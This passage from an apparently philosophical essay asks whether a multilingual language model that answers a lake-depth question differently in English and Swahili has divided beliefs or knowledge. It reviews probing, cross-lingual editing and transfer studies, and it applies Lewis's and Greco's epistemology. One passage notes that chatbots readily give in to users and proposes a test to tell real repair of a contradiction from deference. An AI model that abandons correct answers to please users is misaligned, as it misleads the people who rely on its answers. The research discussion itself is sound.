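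We would expect one divided believer to have a shared code with conflicting marks. Unrelated codes would fit the multitude hypothesis better. A reversed code would mean that A has the right information in both languages and that something else produces the Swahili denial.

There is some evidence for shared codes. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) trained probes to read whether six models internally registered a mathematical problem as solvable. A single probe trained on English, French and Greek together did at least as well as separate probes for each language. But a probe trained on all three can adapt to each one's peculiarities, so training one on English alone and trying it on Greek would be a stricter test. The signal was also strongest in English and weakest in Greek, even in a model specialised for Greek. *Fair Fact-Checking* needed corrections to line up its models' languages,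 which suggests that the codes for truth are similar but not identical.

Probes can also fail within one language. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a method that was over 80 per cent accurate on simple English statements but only 40 to 60 per cent once negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were included. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that results depend heavily on which layer the probe reads, with early layers mostly reflecting surface features of the text. A probe that works in English and fails in Swahili might therefore be reading the wrong layer, in which case its failure would not be evidence about how many believers there are.

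A probe can also pick up something that usually accompanies truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of being believed by most Westerners, which matches truth on nearly all the settled facts that researchers use for training. In A's case, the probe might pick up agreement with texts in the language of the question. If the mark stayed the same in both languages while the answer changed, A would be separating truth from what those texts say. A mark that changed with the answer would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect either agreement with the texts or a false belief learned from Swahili texts. Researchers could then push the Swahili mark towards "true" and see whether A also changed its advice about the cable. If the advice changed, the mark would function much like a belief, wherever it came from.

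Dispositionalists need not accept these criteria and could regard A as one believer whatever code it uses. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves value uniformity partly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to read.

### Which answers are candidates for divided belief?

The strongest candidates for one believer and one proposition in both languages are answers about plain facts whose names and terms translate easily. *Fair Fact-Checking* included many questions that come close to this, such as which countries share a border or what a country's official language is. Questions about people's occupations are weaker candidates, because languages may divide up occupations differently and one person may have several. GPT-4o's verdicts on cycling are weaker still. Llama's answers about work and spare time may reveal a divided attitude, but only if the model isn't adjusting to the audience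 each language suggests.

Model A remains a candidate if it recognises both lakes, understands that the question is about depth, and gives the same false answer when it has to choose a cable. We would also need reason to treat its English and Swahili answers as coming from one subject. The shared network gives us some reason, but not enough. Smolin and Wilder found that after a model had reasoned through a problem, an observer could partly predict its decisions from those it had made after a different line of reasoning. If A's English mistakes similarly helped to predict its Swahili mistakes, and did so better than another model's mistakes, we could reasonably speak of one believer who is divided about the lakes. If they didn't help at all, there might be two believers.

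## Do facts learned or changed in one language reach the others?

The accounts of divided belief differ most over what should happen when a belief changes or meets its contrary. Researchers can teach a model a fact in one language, or edit a fact it already has, and then ask about it in another. They can also ask for a conclusion that needs one premise from each language, mix languages in a single prompt, or show a model its two conflicting answers. For a model divided between English and Swahili, the accounts predict the following:

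| Test | Storage account | Access account | In-between belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach or edit a fact in English, then ask in Swahili | The Swahili answer stays as it was | No prediction | No prediction |
| Ask for a conclusion that needs a premise from each language | The model fails unless both stores are active | The model fails if no row contains both premises | No prediction |
| Mix the languages in one prompt | Both stores may become active, and the model then repairs any conflict | No prediction until the table has a row for mixed prompts | No prediction |
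| Show the model its two answers | The model drops or sets aside the weaker belief | No prediction until the table has a row for this situation | No prediction |

The last two columns are nearly empty because access tables and in-between belief don't specify a mechanism. An access table lists what is available now, so changing one row implies nothing about the others. Likewise, saying that model A is in between believing and not believing implies nothing about how it would respond to new training.

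I don't think this is a weakness in a description, just as a railway timetable is no worse for failing to predict what happens when a bridge closes. The drawback is that almost none of the evidence from these tests can support either account.

To get predictions, we have to add a hypothesis about mechanism. The main alternative to separate stores for each language is that the model has one shared record of a fact, which questions in some languages fail to reach. Editing that record should then change the answers in every language that reaches it. But editing the claim on which A's answers differ wouldn't distinguish the two hypotheses. If Swahili questions don't reach A's record that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika, changing that record won't change the Swahili answer under either one. Editing a fact that A gets right in both languages, such as that Baikal is in Siberia, would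 help distinguish them.

### Editing a fact

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, ran this kind of test in 13 languages. For factual questions that a model already answered correctly, they altered its weights so that it gave a particular false answer in one language, then checked whether it gave the same false answer in the others. When BLOOM, the most multilingual of their models, answered a question correctly in one language, it also did so in a language with a different script 36 per cent of the time on average. A successful edit carried over to such a language only 8.4 per cent of the time. Edits spread much further between languages that share a script, such as French and Italian.

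This favours separate contents, because an answer that survives the edit must depend on something the edit didn't change. The models were small and dated from 2022 and 2023, but a later model shows a similar pattern. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3.1 8B in English. On one standard set of facts, the most successful method led the model to prefer the new answer to the old one in 97 per cent of cases in English, 90 per cent in German, and 54 to 59 per cent in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. A model that had never known the original fact in Urdu might prefer the new answer about half the time by chance, so the lowest figures could mean almost no transfer.

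The mathematics of these methods helps to explain the result. They treat part of the network as a lookup table. The subject of the question produces a list of numbers called a *key*, and a grid of weights turns the key into another list, the *value*, which helps to produce the answer. An English edit changes the weights so that the English key, k₁, yields a value that differs from the old one by r₁. If the same question in another language produces the key k₂, the simplest method changes its value by α × r₁, where

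α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

Here C describes how keys are usually distributed. α is 1 when the two keys are identical, so the whole change carries over to the other language, and 0 when they have nothing in common. In Llama, α reached about 0.4 for German but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu.

The change that reaches another language may also be the wrong one. Suppose r₁ is (1, 0), but the Hindi value would have to change by (0.3, 0.9) to produce the new answer. Even if α were exactly 0.3, the edit would supply only (0.3, 0), leaving out the 0.9. Verma and colleagues found large missing components like this in every language and method they examined. *CLM-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that the best edits for two languages point in almost unrelated directions, and that an edit made in both languages at once is nearly the sum of the two separate edits.

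A model may store a fact in one record shared across languages even when an edit made in English doesn't change its answers in other languages. Verma and colleagues warn that the layer where a method writes its edit need not be the layer where the model stores the fact. An edit might leave the shared record intact and add an exception that only English questions trigger. If so, the edit's failure to spread is evidence about the exception rather than the original belief.

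I would give more weight to an edit that spreads to other languages than to one that doesn't, because a change made only in English can reach Spanish only by a route the two languages share. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) edited models in English, for example to say that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC, and found that edits could reach languages not used in the editing. This suggests that the models share knowledge across languages, though it doesn't show how much.

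An edit may also change a model's wording without changing anything we would call a belief. *Portability* is meant to detect this by measuring whether the model can use the new fact, not just repeat it. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) reports better portability between English and Chinese with a method designed to spread edits. Because the method trains the model to carry facts across languages, its success doesn't support either hypothesis about how an ordinary model stores them.

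A good test of model A would combine these precautions. Researchers could edit its English answer so that Baikal is in Mongolia, then ask in English which visa a visitor to the lake needs. If A still recommended a Russian visa, the edit would have changed only the wording of A's answer, and there would be no point in checking the Swahili. If A recommended a Mongolian visa in English and a Russian one in Swahili, and this pattern held for many such facts and several editing methods, that would be fairly strong evidence of separate contents for the two languages.

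### Teaching a new fact

Ordinary training is a more natural way to give a model a fact than editing its weights directly. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) describes training GPT-4o-mini on fictional facts in English. The model then answered 97 per cent of questions about them correctly in English and 19 per cent in Zulu. The new facts also transferred more easily between similar languages. This result favours neither hypothesis, because the gap between English and Zulu could come from separate stores or from a shared record that the model rarely retrieves when asked in Zulu. Weak Zulu would widen the gap in either case.

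In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small English model and trained it further on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. If the model could then answer in Persian that Einstein died in Princeton, the fact had probably carried over from English. Each question had five possible answers, and the researchers chose wrong options that were plausible. For a Persian-born poet, for instance, the wrong birthplaces would be other Iranian cities.

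The model was right in Persian on 39.9 per cent of the facts it knew in English and 24.4 per cent of those it didn't. The original English model, which had seen no Persian, scored 27.5 and 24.1 per cent on the corresponding groups, so most of the difference is not explained by the facts known in English being easier. If the trained model knew some facts in Persian and scored 26 per cent on the rest, as the original model did overall, it had carried over about 19 per cent of the facts it knew in English.

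Transfer depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned a subject. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions hardly transferred, while the model got about half of the facts right for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reported compatible results for OLMo-7B, whose recall mostly followed how often a fact appeared in the training text, whatever the language. The model could also recall some rare facts in other languages because it had learned them in English.

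These two studies favour partial sharing, but they also show that the sharing can be weak, since the Persian model failed to use most of what it had learned in English. Its training included no Persian text about these subjects, so its wrong answers were probably guesses. The experiment therefore explains how a model can lack knowledge in one language, but not how it can hold a settled false belief there, as A seems to.

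Another result, more suggestive about A, came when Oji and colleagues put the subjects' names back into the Persian text in neutral sentences that revealed nothing about them. If unfamiliar names were the main obstacle, this should have helped, but overall accuracy in Persian fell from 32.4 to 28.0 per cent. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model may have formed a shallow, purely Persian representation of each subject, which weakened its link to the English facts. Such a representation would be the beginning of a separate store. They also offer a more ordinary explanation, that repetitive text makes models worse.

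### Facts that only one Wikipedia records

The best-known test of transfer in finished models is *ECLeKTic*, which Piratla and colleagues used for their Wikipedia questions. To build it, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) found articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, wrote 384 questions about them, and translated each question into the other 11 languages. One question asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer, Tobias Meister, is well known in Germany but probably appears rarely in Hindi or Korean texts.

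The *transfer score* is the share of questions a model answers correctly in another language, out of those it answers correctly in the original language. GPT-4o scored 67 per cent, Gemini 2.0 Pro 65 per cent and the small OLMo 2 model 17 per cent. Gemini's score was 100 per cent from German to Indonesian, which use the same alphabet, and 23.5 per cent from Portuguese to Japanese. Within one family of models, larger versions answered more questions correctly, but a fivefold increase in size beyond 14 billion parameters raised the transfer score by only about 7 points.

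Without hints, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 62 per cent. Telling it to use what it knew in other languages barely changed this, but naming the right language raised the score to 70 per cent, and adding the title of the original article raised it to 76. When the researchers supplied the article itself, in its original language, the score was 96. The model could therefore understand the question and translate the answer, but it often failed to recall the fact from memory.

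I would rely more on the first successful hint than on the second, because in the Brad Pitt example the article is about Tobias Meister, so its title gives the answer away. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) tested a narrower hint, giving the name of the key person or thing in the original language at the start of the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points for questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points for others. This suggests that names are a small part of the barrier.

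Naming the language adds no information about the fact, so the 8-point gain suggests that the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it. Like other hints, though, the word "German" might work by activating a separate store of facts learned in German. The test can't easily rule this out, because its facts were chosen to be scarce outside one language, and a model is unlikely to have learned a conflicting version in another.

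### Thinking in another language before answering

If a fact is easier to reach in one language, a model might do better by thinking in that language first. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, tried this with multiple-choice questions about facts connected with China, Korea and the Arab world. They asked each question in its original language and in English translation, and then added instructions such as "Think in Korean and answer in English." The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite were:

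| Questions | Original language | English | English, after thinking in the original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 78.1% | 67.6% | 69.3% |
| Chinese | 71.7% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Arabic | 83.8% | 77.5% | 78.2% |

The instruction recovered between about an eighth and a third of the accuracy the model lost when the questions were translated. The gain in Chinese is the hardest to interpret, because the model replied in English only 28 per cent of the time despite the instruction. Thinking in another language can also lower accuracy, which fell from 78.1 to 75.3 per cent when the model thought in English about the original Korean questions.

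Kang and Kim then trained a Llama model further on 100,000 statements about Korean culture. It scored 62.9 per cent on the Korean questions in English after ordinary training, and 64.5 per cent when "Let's think in Korean" came before each training statement. The statements weren't directly related to the questions, so the difference probably reflects better use of facts that the model already had. But the difference is small and comes from one model and one language.

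Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, obtained much larger gains by having six models work through the question in another language. Each model considered where the fact came from, chose a language, answered in it and translated the answer back. This raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by 15 points, compared with 6 points for reasoning in the language of the question with the same amount of compute. The difference is the best evidence that the change of language matters, and not just the extra reasoning.

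The benefit extended to facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. For these facts, at least one of 13 attempts was right 86 per cent of the time when the attempts were in different languages, compared with 76 per cent when all were in the language of the question. The models must therefore have stored many facts that they were unlikely to produce in the language of the question, even when asked repeatedly, which also supports the explanation that the knowledge is present but not retrieved.

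A more revealing test of model A would be to ask the question in English and tell A to think in Swahili first. If Swahili merely makes the right record harder to reach, A should become less reliable, as it would with any distraction. If A firmly answered "Tanganyika", and did so only after thinking in Swahili, the false information would have come with the language, as we would expect if the two languages had separate contents. The reverse test, in which A thinks in English about a Swahili question, is less revealing because the answer "Baikal" would show only that A still had its English information.

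### Premises from two languages

The second test is whether a model can draw a conclusion when it has learned each premise in a different language. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, studied a simpler version, with the premises in two documents in the prompt. One question was what government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one gives Temple's post as chief of protocol.

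On English questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 56.1 out of 100 when both documents were in English and 50.8 when at least one was in another language. The score measures how closely the words of the answer match the correct ones. Most of the drop came from cases where the second document, which contained the answer, was in another language. The score was 55.5 when only the first document was in another language and 48.6 when only the second was. The model could still combine some information across languages in chains of three or four documents.

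These results favour neither hypothesis, because tests with supplied documents don't show how a model stores what it learned in training. But if a model failed to combine two facts it had learned in different languages, these results would rule out a general inability to reason across languages as the explanation.

*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) comes closer by testing models in five languages on two-step questions they must answer from memory. But for each language, it keeps only questions where the model knows both steps in that language. No published study seems to have tested whether a model can combine two stored premises when it can recall one only in one language and the other only in another.

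A researcher could test whether A can combine facts learned in different languages by training it on two invented ones. English texts would say that the ship *Zarya* works on Lake Baikal, and Swahili texts would say that Neema Mushi is its captain. The researcher would then ask A which lake Mushi works on. Suppose that A, when asked in English, recalls the ship's lake 90 per cent of the time and its captain 40 per cent of the time. If it recalls each fact independently and combines them whenever it recalls both, it should answer correctly about 36 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.4). A much lower rate would suggest that A can't combine facts across the two languages, but only if it did well on a matching pair learned entirely in English. The comparison is needed because models often fail at two-step recall in a single language too.

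### When both sides of a conflict are in view

The storage account predicts that a model will repair a conflict between two claims when both are active. Ki and colleagues approximated this by giving models pairs of conflicting documents, one in English and one in another language. They used only questions that a model got wrong without the documents, so its earlier beliefs should have mattered little. A model that had settled on one version of the facts would have given that version in both languages.

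None of the eight models did so reliably. On average, they gave the non-English document's answer 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that document's language than when it was in English. The pattern held when the researchers swapped the two versions. After the swap, GPT-5.5 gave the English document's answer to 76.5 per cent of English questions but 20.4 per cent of non-English questions. These results show that giving a model both versions is not enough to make it resolve the conflict between them, but they don't favour either hypothesis about stored beliefs.

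A bilingual conversation with A would raise a different problem. In one experiment, Diskind and colleagues had models answer in a language of their choice and then work through the question again in English. The answer stayed the same in 99 per cent of cases. If A answered "Baikal" in English and then again in Swahili, it might only be repeating itself. We would have to try both orders. If A always kept its first answer, the agreement would not be evidence about belief. If A ended up with "Baikal" whichever language came first, its English information would be the stronger, and the storage account's prediction would be correct.

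The most direct test is to tell A that it has contradicted itself. Mizumoto and colleagues describe several ways a chatbot might respond when told that its English and Japanese answers about knowing how to ski or sing conflict. It might retract an answer, or stand by both because it takes the questions to be different. Standing by both could be right for those questions, but not for the one about the lakes. No published study seems to have shown a model its conflicting answers about a plain fact in a way that separates a change of belief from a tendency to agree with the user.

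The separation matters because chatbots readily give in to users, as Sokol and colleagues found even for very secure claims. If A withdrew its Swahili answer after a user pointed out the conflict, it might have compared the two claims and dropped the weaker one, or just inferred that the user wanted a retraction.

Telling A that it has contradicted itself when it hasn't would help to distinguish repair from deference. A researcher could collect 100 claims on which A gives opposite answers in the two languages and 100 on which its answers agree. For each claim, the researcher would show A two conflicting answers, describe both as its own, and ask which is right without hinting at a preference. The researcher would also vary the order of the answers and the language of the request. Suppose A abandoned the answer it usually gives in the language of the request for 45 of the genuine conflicts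 and 40 of the invented ones. Nearly all of its apparent repairs could then be deference. If the figures were 45 and 3, A would be responding to something about its own information, and the researcher could ask, in the same conversation, how much cable to pack for each lake.

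## Does the model know the fact?

Nobody can know something false. Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika, so model A can't know in Swahili that Tanganyika is deeper, however firmly it gives that answer. It is unclear whether A knows that Baikal is deeper, since it affirms this in English and denies it in Swahili. Here, as with belief, saying that a model "knows" something leaves open whether it has knowledge in the full sense.

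### Four rules for attributing knowledge

Under the most generous rule, which we can call the *any-language rule*, A knows the fact if it answers correctly in at least one language, and not by luck. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, tentatively proposes a similar rule for people whose minds are divided into compartments. He suggests that a person knows whatever any of their compartments knows, though he finds it awkward to ask what the whole person knows. His example is two philosophers walking in the bush while discussing far-fetched ways they might be wrong about everything. Lewis thinks that attending to such possibilities destroys ordinary knowledge while the attention lasts, yet the walkers plainly still know where they are going. He explains that the compartment in charge of the conversation has lost its knowledge, while the one in charge of navigation has kept it.

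The storage account leads naturally to the same rule. If A's English store contains a true and well-grounded belief about the lakes, that belief seems to be knowledge regardless of what the Swahili store contains.

Under the *every-language rule*, a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly in every language it understands. The rule resembles the stricter of Lewis's 1982 definitions of belief, which required every fragment to agree. It also fits the traditional view of belief that Norby favours.

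On the *relative rule*, a model can know a fact in one language but not in another. Access tables support this rule because they can have a separate row for each language. The philosopher Greco takes a similar view of people in *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*. He borrows Jack Marley-Payne's example of Serena, a tennis player who plans her rallies so that a cross-court shot will wrong-foot her opponent. She can't explain what she is doing, and some of what she says about it is false. According to Greco, Serena knows for the purpose of playing, but not for the purpose of talking, that the shot will work. The belief that guides her play counts as knowledge because it is true and, given her years of training, not true by accident.

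The *graded rule* allows a model to know a fact to some degree, which fits the idea of in-between belief. If knowing requires believing, and A only partly matches the pattern of a believer, then A only partly knows the fact.

If we assume for now that consistent right answers aren't lucky, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any language | Knows | Knows | Does not know |
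| Every language | Does not know | Does not know | Does not know |
| Relative to a language | Knows in English only | Knows in Swahili only | Knows in neither |
| Graded | Partly knows | Partly knows | Hardly knows, if at all |

Only the relative rule distinguishes A from B.

### Lucky answers

The any-language rule is easy to satisfy by luck. PolyFact, for example, contains each four-option question in twelve languages. A program that chose at random would get all twelve wrong only about 3 per cent of the time (0.75¹²). If one right answer were enough, the rule would credit this program with knowing about 97 per cent of the facts. We therefore need to compare a model's score with the *chance baseline*, the score that guessing would achieve under the same rule, which here is about 97 per cent rather than the 25 per cent for a single question.

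Asking repeatedly helps distinguish knowledge from guessing. A gave 19 right answers in 20 English trials, and a fair coin would do at least that well about once in 50,000 attempts. C gave 11, which is no evidence of knowledge, because a coin would do at least as well 41 per cent of the time.

But a model can be right every time by luck. Suppose it has an arbitrary preference for one answer in each language and always gives it. In a language where that answer happens to be true, the model will be right 20 times out of 20. Lewis discusses a similar case from Bertrand Russell. A clock stopped weeks ago at 4:39, and someone happens to look at it at 4:39. They get the time right but don't know it, because they could as easily have looked at 4:22 and formed the same belief. On Lewis's theory, you know something only if your evidence rules out every possibility in which you're wrong, except those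 you can properly ignore. You can't properly ignore a possibility that closely resembles what actually happened, such as looking at the stopped clock at 4:22.

Researchers can detect this kind of luck by asking *nearby questions*, which a model that knew the fact should also get right but a lucky one might not. To check whether a model always answers "Baikal", they can ask which of the two lakes is shallower. To check whether it always picks the more famous lake, they can ask about other pairs, such as Lake Victoria and Lake Malawi, where the more famous lake is much shallower. A model that relied on fame would resemble the traveller in another of Lewis's examples, who is right that a building is a barn but doesn't know it, because most things in the region that look like barns are fake.

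Researchers who look for knowledge in more languages also need to ask more nearby questions. Suppose a model's arbitrary preferences have an even chance of being right on each of five yes-or-no questions. The model will get all five right in a given language about 3 per cent of the time, but in at least one of twelve languages about 32 per cent of the time. With ten questions, the chance of getting them all right in at least one of the twelve languages falls to about 1 per cent.

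Lewis's principle can make knowledge too hard to lose even when luck isn't involved. *Compartmentalized Knowledge* (Spectre 2018) returns to the two walkers. If a walker's navigating compartment knows that she is walking in the bush, it also knows what follows, including that she isn't a brain in a vat. By Lewis's principle, the whole walker then knows this too, even while she is discussing the possibility that she is one. This contradicts Lewis's central claim that attending to such a possibility destroys the knowledge that it is false.

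The any-language rule has a similar result for A. Suppose a user shows A a convincing but mistaken survey in a Swahili conversation, and A reasonably concludes that Tanganyika is deeper. We would still have to say that A knows Baikal is deeper, because its English answers haven't changed.

### Must the model be right in every language?

The every-language rule is too strict for people. The bilingual researcher who recalls a phone number easily in Romanian but not in English surely knows it. The rule also implies that a model could lose knowledge of a fact by learning another language. Suppose a model trained only on English knows which lake is deeper, and its developers then train it on Swahili texts that name the wrong lake. The rule would imply that the model no longer knew which lake is deeper, even if its English answers stayed the same.

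We could excuse a model's failures in a language it understands poorly, but we would need a test of understanding that didn't depend on the answer in question. Otherwise we could excuse any wrong answer by treating it as evidence of poor understanding. One test is to give the model a Swahili passage that states the depths of both lakes and ask which is deeper. If it can answer from the passage, poor Swahili is not a good excuse for its failure to answer from memory.

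The strict rule would be useful to a company that promised its customers the same correct answer in every language, because it shows how rarely OLMo-2 was right in all twelve of PolyFact's languages. But it would be strange to conclude that OLMo-2 knew almost none of the facts.

Requiring the right answer in a majority of languages would be less strict. Spectre mentions a similar principle for compartments. The majority rule gives no clear result for A, which is right in one of two languages, and in other cases the result depends on how we count languages. Suppose a model affirms a fact in English and French and denies it in Hindi and Urdu. The languages are tied if we count Hindi and Urdu separately, but if we treat them as two forms of one language, as many linguists do, the model affirms the fact in two of three languages and so counts as knowing it.

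### What does the model know overall?

The relative rule doesn't have these problems, but people often want to know what a model knows without specifying a language. Spectre is doubtful about tying knowledge to compartments. People say things like "as a judge, I think", but he observes that such phrases are less common with "know" and usually signal special expertise. It sounds more natural to say that someone knows the multiplication table in Spanish, though this may only mean they can recite it in Spanish.

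Spectre also argues that this approach can't explain, as Lewis wanted to, how one person can know two things without knowing what follows from them together. Suppose A knows only in English that the ship *Zarya* works on Lake Baikal, and only in Swahili that Neema Mushi is its captain. The any-language rule implies that A as a whole knows both facts, and we can add that it has failed to combine them. But if we can speak only of what A knows in each language, it is as though two people each knew one of the facts.

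One solution, which Spectre credits to David Enoch, is that a subject knows whatever a relevant compartment knows. Spectre thinks this would be an arbitrary way to rescue Lewis's theory. The solution seems less arbitrary for language models, because someone who asks what a model knows usually has particular users in mind. The answer to "Does it know which lake is deeper?" is no for a school in Dar es Salaam that wants A for geography lessons in Swahili, but yes for a school in London. When nobody has specified the users, the best answer is to name the languages.

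### How much does the model know?

The graded rule gives an overall answer without choosing a language, but it needs a measure of degree. Overall accuracy doesn't work because it is 0.525 for all three models. We could instead score each language from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. With two possible answers, the score is (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5, and we could count negative scores as zero. Model A then scores 0.90 in English and 0 in Swahili, for an average of 0.45. Model B also averages 0.45, and Model C averages 0.05.

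If we keep the negative scores, A gets −0.80 in Swahili, and its average falls to 0.05, the same as C's. We therefore have to decide whether a firm false answer in one language shows only a lack of knowledge in that language or also counts against knowledge shown in another.

Knowledge can also come in degrees within one language. Lewis looks around his study for his cat, Possum, and doesn't see him. In many contexts, we can say that Lewis knows Possum isn't there. If he also checks the closed drawers, he knows it better, because he has eliminated a possibility he had only been ignoring. Better knowledge is more likely to survive when someone raises a new possibility of error. If a user suggested in English that surveys had missed the deepest part of Tanganyika, and A kept its answer with good reasons, A might know very well in English that Baikal is deeper. A single number for A's degree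 of knowledge would mix the stability of its knowledge within a language with the number of languages in which it is right.

### Does the Swahili denial defeat the English knowledge?

A's denials might *defeat* its knowledge, so that it doesn't know which lake is deeper even when it answers correctly in English. Or A might know which lake is deeper but be unable to use that knowledge in Swahili.

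Lewis's theory supports defeat if A is a single subject. By his Rule of Belief, we can't ignore a possibility that the subject believes, or ought to believe, to a sufficiently high degree. If A is 90 per cent confident in Swahili that Tanganyika is deeper, we can't ignore that possibility, so A knows that Baikal is deeper only if its evidence rules out Tanganyika. For Lewis, evidence rules out a possibility if the subject's experience and memory would be different in it. The closest thing A has to memory is what training left in its weights, and that would be the same if Tanganyika were deeper but the training texts were the same. Normally we could ignore this possibility because testimony is fairly reliable, but A's confidence in Tanganyika means we can't.

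Lewis also suggests treating each compartment as a subject. A's English compartment gives a probability of only about 5 per cent to Tanganyika being deeper, which is probably low enough to ignore unless a mistake would be disastrous. That compartment therefore knows that Baikal is deeper, and by Lewis's principle so does A. So on Lewis's theory, A knows this if we treat it as two subjects but not if we treat it as one. Spectre adds that Lewis's view doesn't rule out knowing something while believing it to be false.

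Whether A knows the fact also depends on what causes the denial. If A has the right information in Swahili but a late step reverses the answer, A still knows the fact but fails to express it. A failed search can have a similar effect. Elga and Rayo point out that if someone tells you that "dreamt" ends in "mt", you may think "I knew that already". You could be right even if you had just concluded that no English word ends that way.

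The case for defeat is stronger if A relies on the false claim whenever it uses Swahili, for example when it recommends a cable. Even then, it is hard to see why a belief that plays no part in A's English answers should defeat the knowledge behind them. We don't usually say that people lose knowledge because they also have a mistaken belief that never affects how they use that knowledge.

The conflict can still be evidence that A's English answers are less reliable than they look. Suppose researchers find 100 claims on which A firmly gives opposite answers in the two languages. If the English answer is right on 90 of them, English speakers can largely disregard the conflict. If it is right on only 55, A's English answers to such questions are only slightly more accurate than coin tosses, and A is like the traveller among the fake barns.

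### Can a model know what it does not believe?

The argument from in-between belief to partial knowledge assumes that knowing requires believing. Most philosophers accept this, but one example suggests otherwise. Suppose a student learned the depth of Lake Baikal years ago and thinks she has forgotten it. In an exam she writes "1,642 metres", convinced that she is guessing. She seems to know the answer, since she learned it and has just produced it, but she doesn't seem to believe it. Lewis accepts such a case, citing A. D. Woozley and Colin Radford. Radford's 1966 paper made the unconfident examinee a standard example.

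Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed but drives towards it the next day. Ben can later say both "I knew the bridge was closed" and "I forgot the bridge was closed". Schwitzgebel thinks Ben knows that the bridge is closed but is in between believing and not believing it, and suggests that knowledge may be something like a capacity, whereas belief is more like a tendency. You may know that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou even if you usually struggle to recall it.

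Schwitzgebel also mentions a 2008 survey by Myers-Schulz in which undergraduates were often willing to say that someone knew something without saying that the person believed it. When asked directly, a majority agreed that it was possible to know something without believing it. Schwitzgebel notes that further research is needed to show whether people would say the same about cases like Ben's. He and Myers-Schulz wrote a paper on the subject in 2013.

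Defenders of the traditional view can reply that the student does believe the answer but doesn't realise it. Something led her to write 1,642, and a representationalist would naturally say that it was a stored belief. Defenders can also question what surveys show, because people often use "believe" to express doubt, as in "I believe so". Someone who won't say that the student believes the answer may only be refusing to describe it as her opinion.

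A is not much like the student, because it is confident in both languages. Her closest counterpart would be a model that kept giving the right answer while calling it a guess. But if knowledge is a capacity, A could know the fact without clearly believing it, and the graded rule would lose its main support. The any-language rule would then look more attractive, since A has the capacity to answer correctly. We would still have to limit how much help A gets. An English name or an instruction to think in English might reveal a capacity A already has, whereas an encyclopedia article would supply the answer.

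We could also argue from knowledge to belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) discusses the argument that models know a great deal about the world, that knowing something requires believing it, and that models therefore have beliefs. For example, many models can say what the capital of France is, so it is natural to say they know it. If Schwitzgebel is right that knowing something doesn't require believing it, the argument fails.

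Hofweber and colleagues accept the link between knowledge and belief but consider the argument too simple. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, and about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Similarly, A's English answers may give users knowledge without A having any.

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a state is a belief only if its standard of correctness is truth. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, it isn't a mistake to imagine that you are, but it is a mistake to believe it. In basic training, the standard is how well the model predicts text, so a state that helps it predict a false Swahili sentence about Tanganyika meets that standard. Hofweber and colleagues think later training can make truth the standard for the model's states, for example when human raters reward truthful replies.

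This suggests that A's two answers could differ in kind. If developers had rewarded truthfulness only in English conversations, A might express a belief about the lakes when it answers in English but only predict text when it answers in Swahili. It could then know that Baikal is deeper and have no contrary belief to defeat that knowledge. Hofweber and colleagues don't discuss such a case, and training in English may well affect a model's states in other languages too. The explanation also wouldn't work for B, which gives the false answer in English.

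### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Many philosophers describe the unconfident student as knowing the answer without knowing that she knows it. That would make her a counterexample to the *KK principle*, which in its simplest form is the claim that if you know something, you know that you know it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*). Greco (2012) defends the principle in *Epistemic levels* and argues that many apparent counterexamples can be explained without giving it up. His later work on fragmentation offers an explanation that fits language models well.

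He discusses a clock with no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. Suppose the hand is at 53, and you can see only that it is between 52 and 54. You also know that your eyesight always leaves a margin of one on each side. If you knew that 52 to 54 was exactly the range your eyesight gave you, you could work out that the hand was at 53, which is more than you can see. So you seem to know that the hand is between 52 and 54 without knowing that you know this.

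Greco replies that different information may guide different tasks. If you quickly reach for the hand ten times, you may touch a point between 52 and 54 every time. But if someone asks whether you ever touched a point below 52, you may have to say you don't know. You can use the range from 52 to 54 when reaching, but the information you can use when talking doesn't settle what guides your reaching. There is no single task for which you have the knowledge but don't know that you have it.

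The same approach offers another way to explain the student example. She may believe and know the depth for the purpose of filling in the exam, but not for the purpose of judging her own performance. We then don't need to say that, for any one purpose, she knows the depth without believing it.

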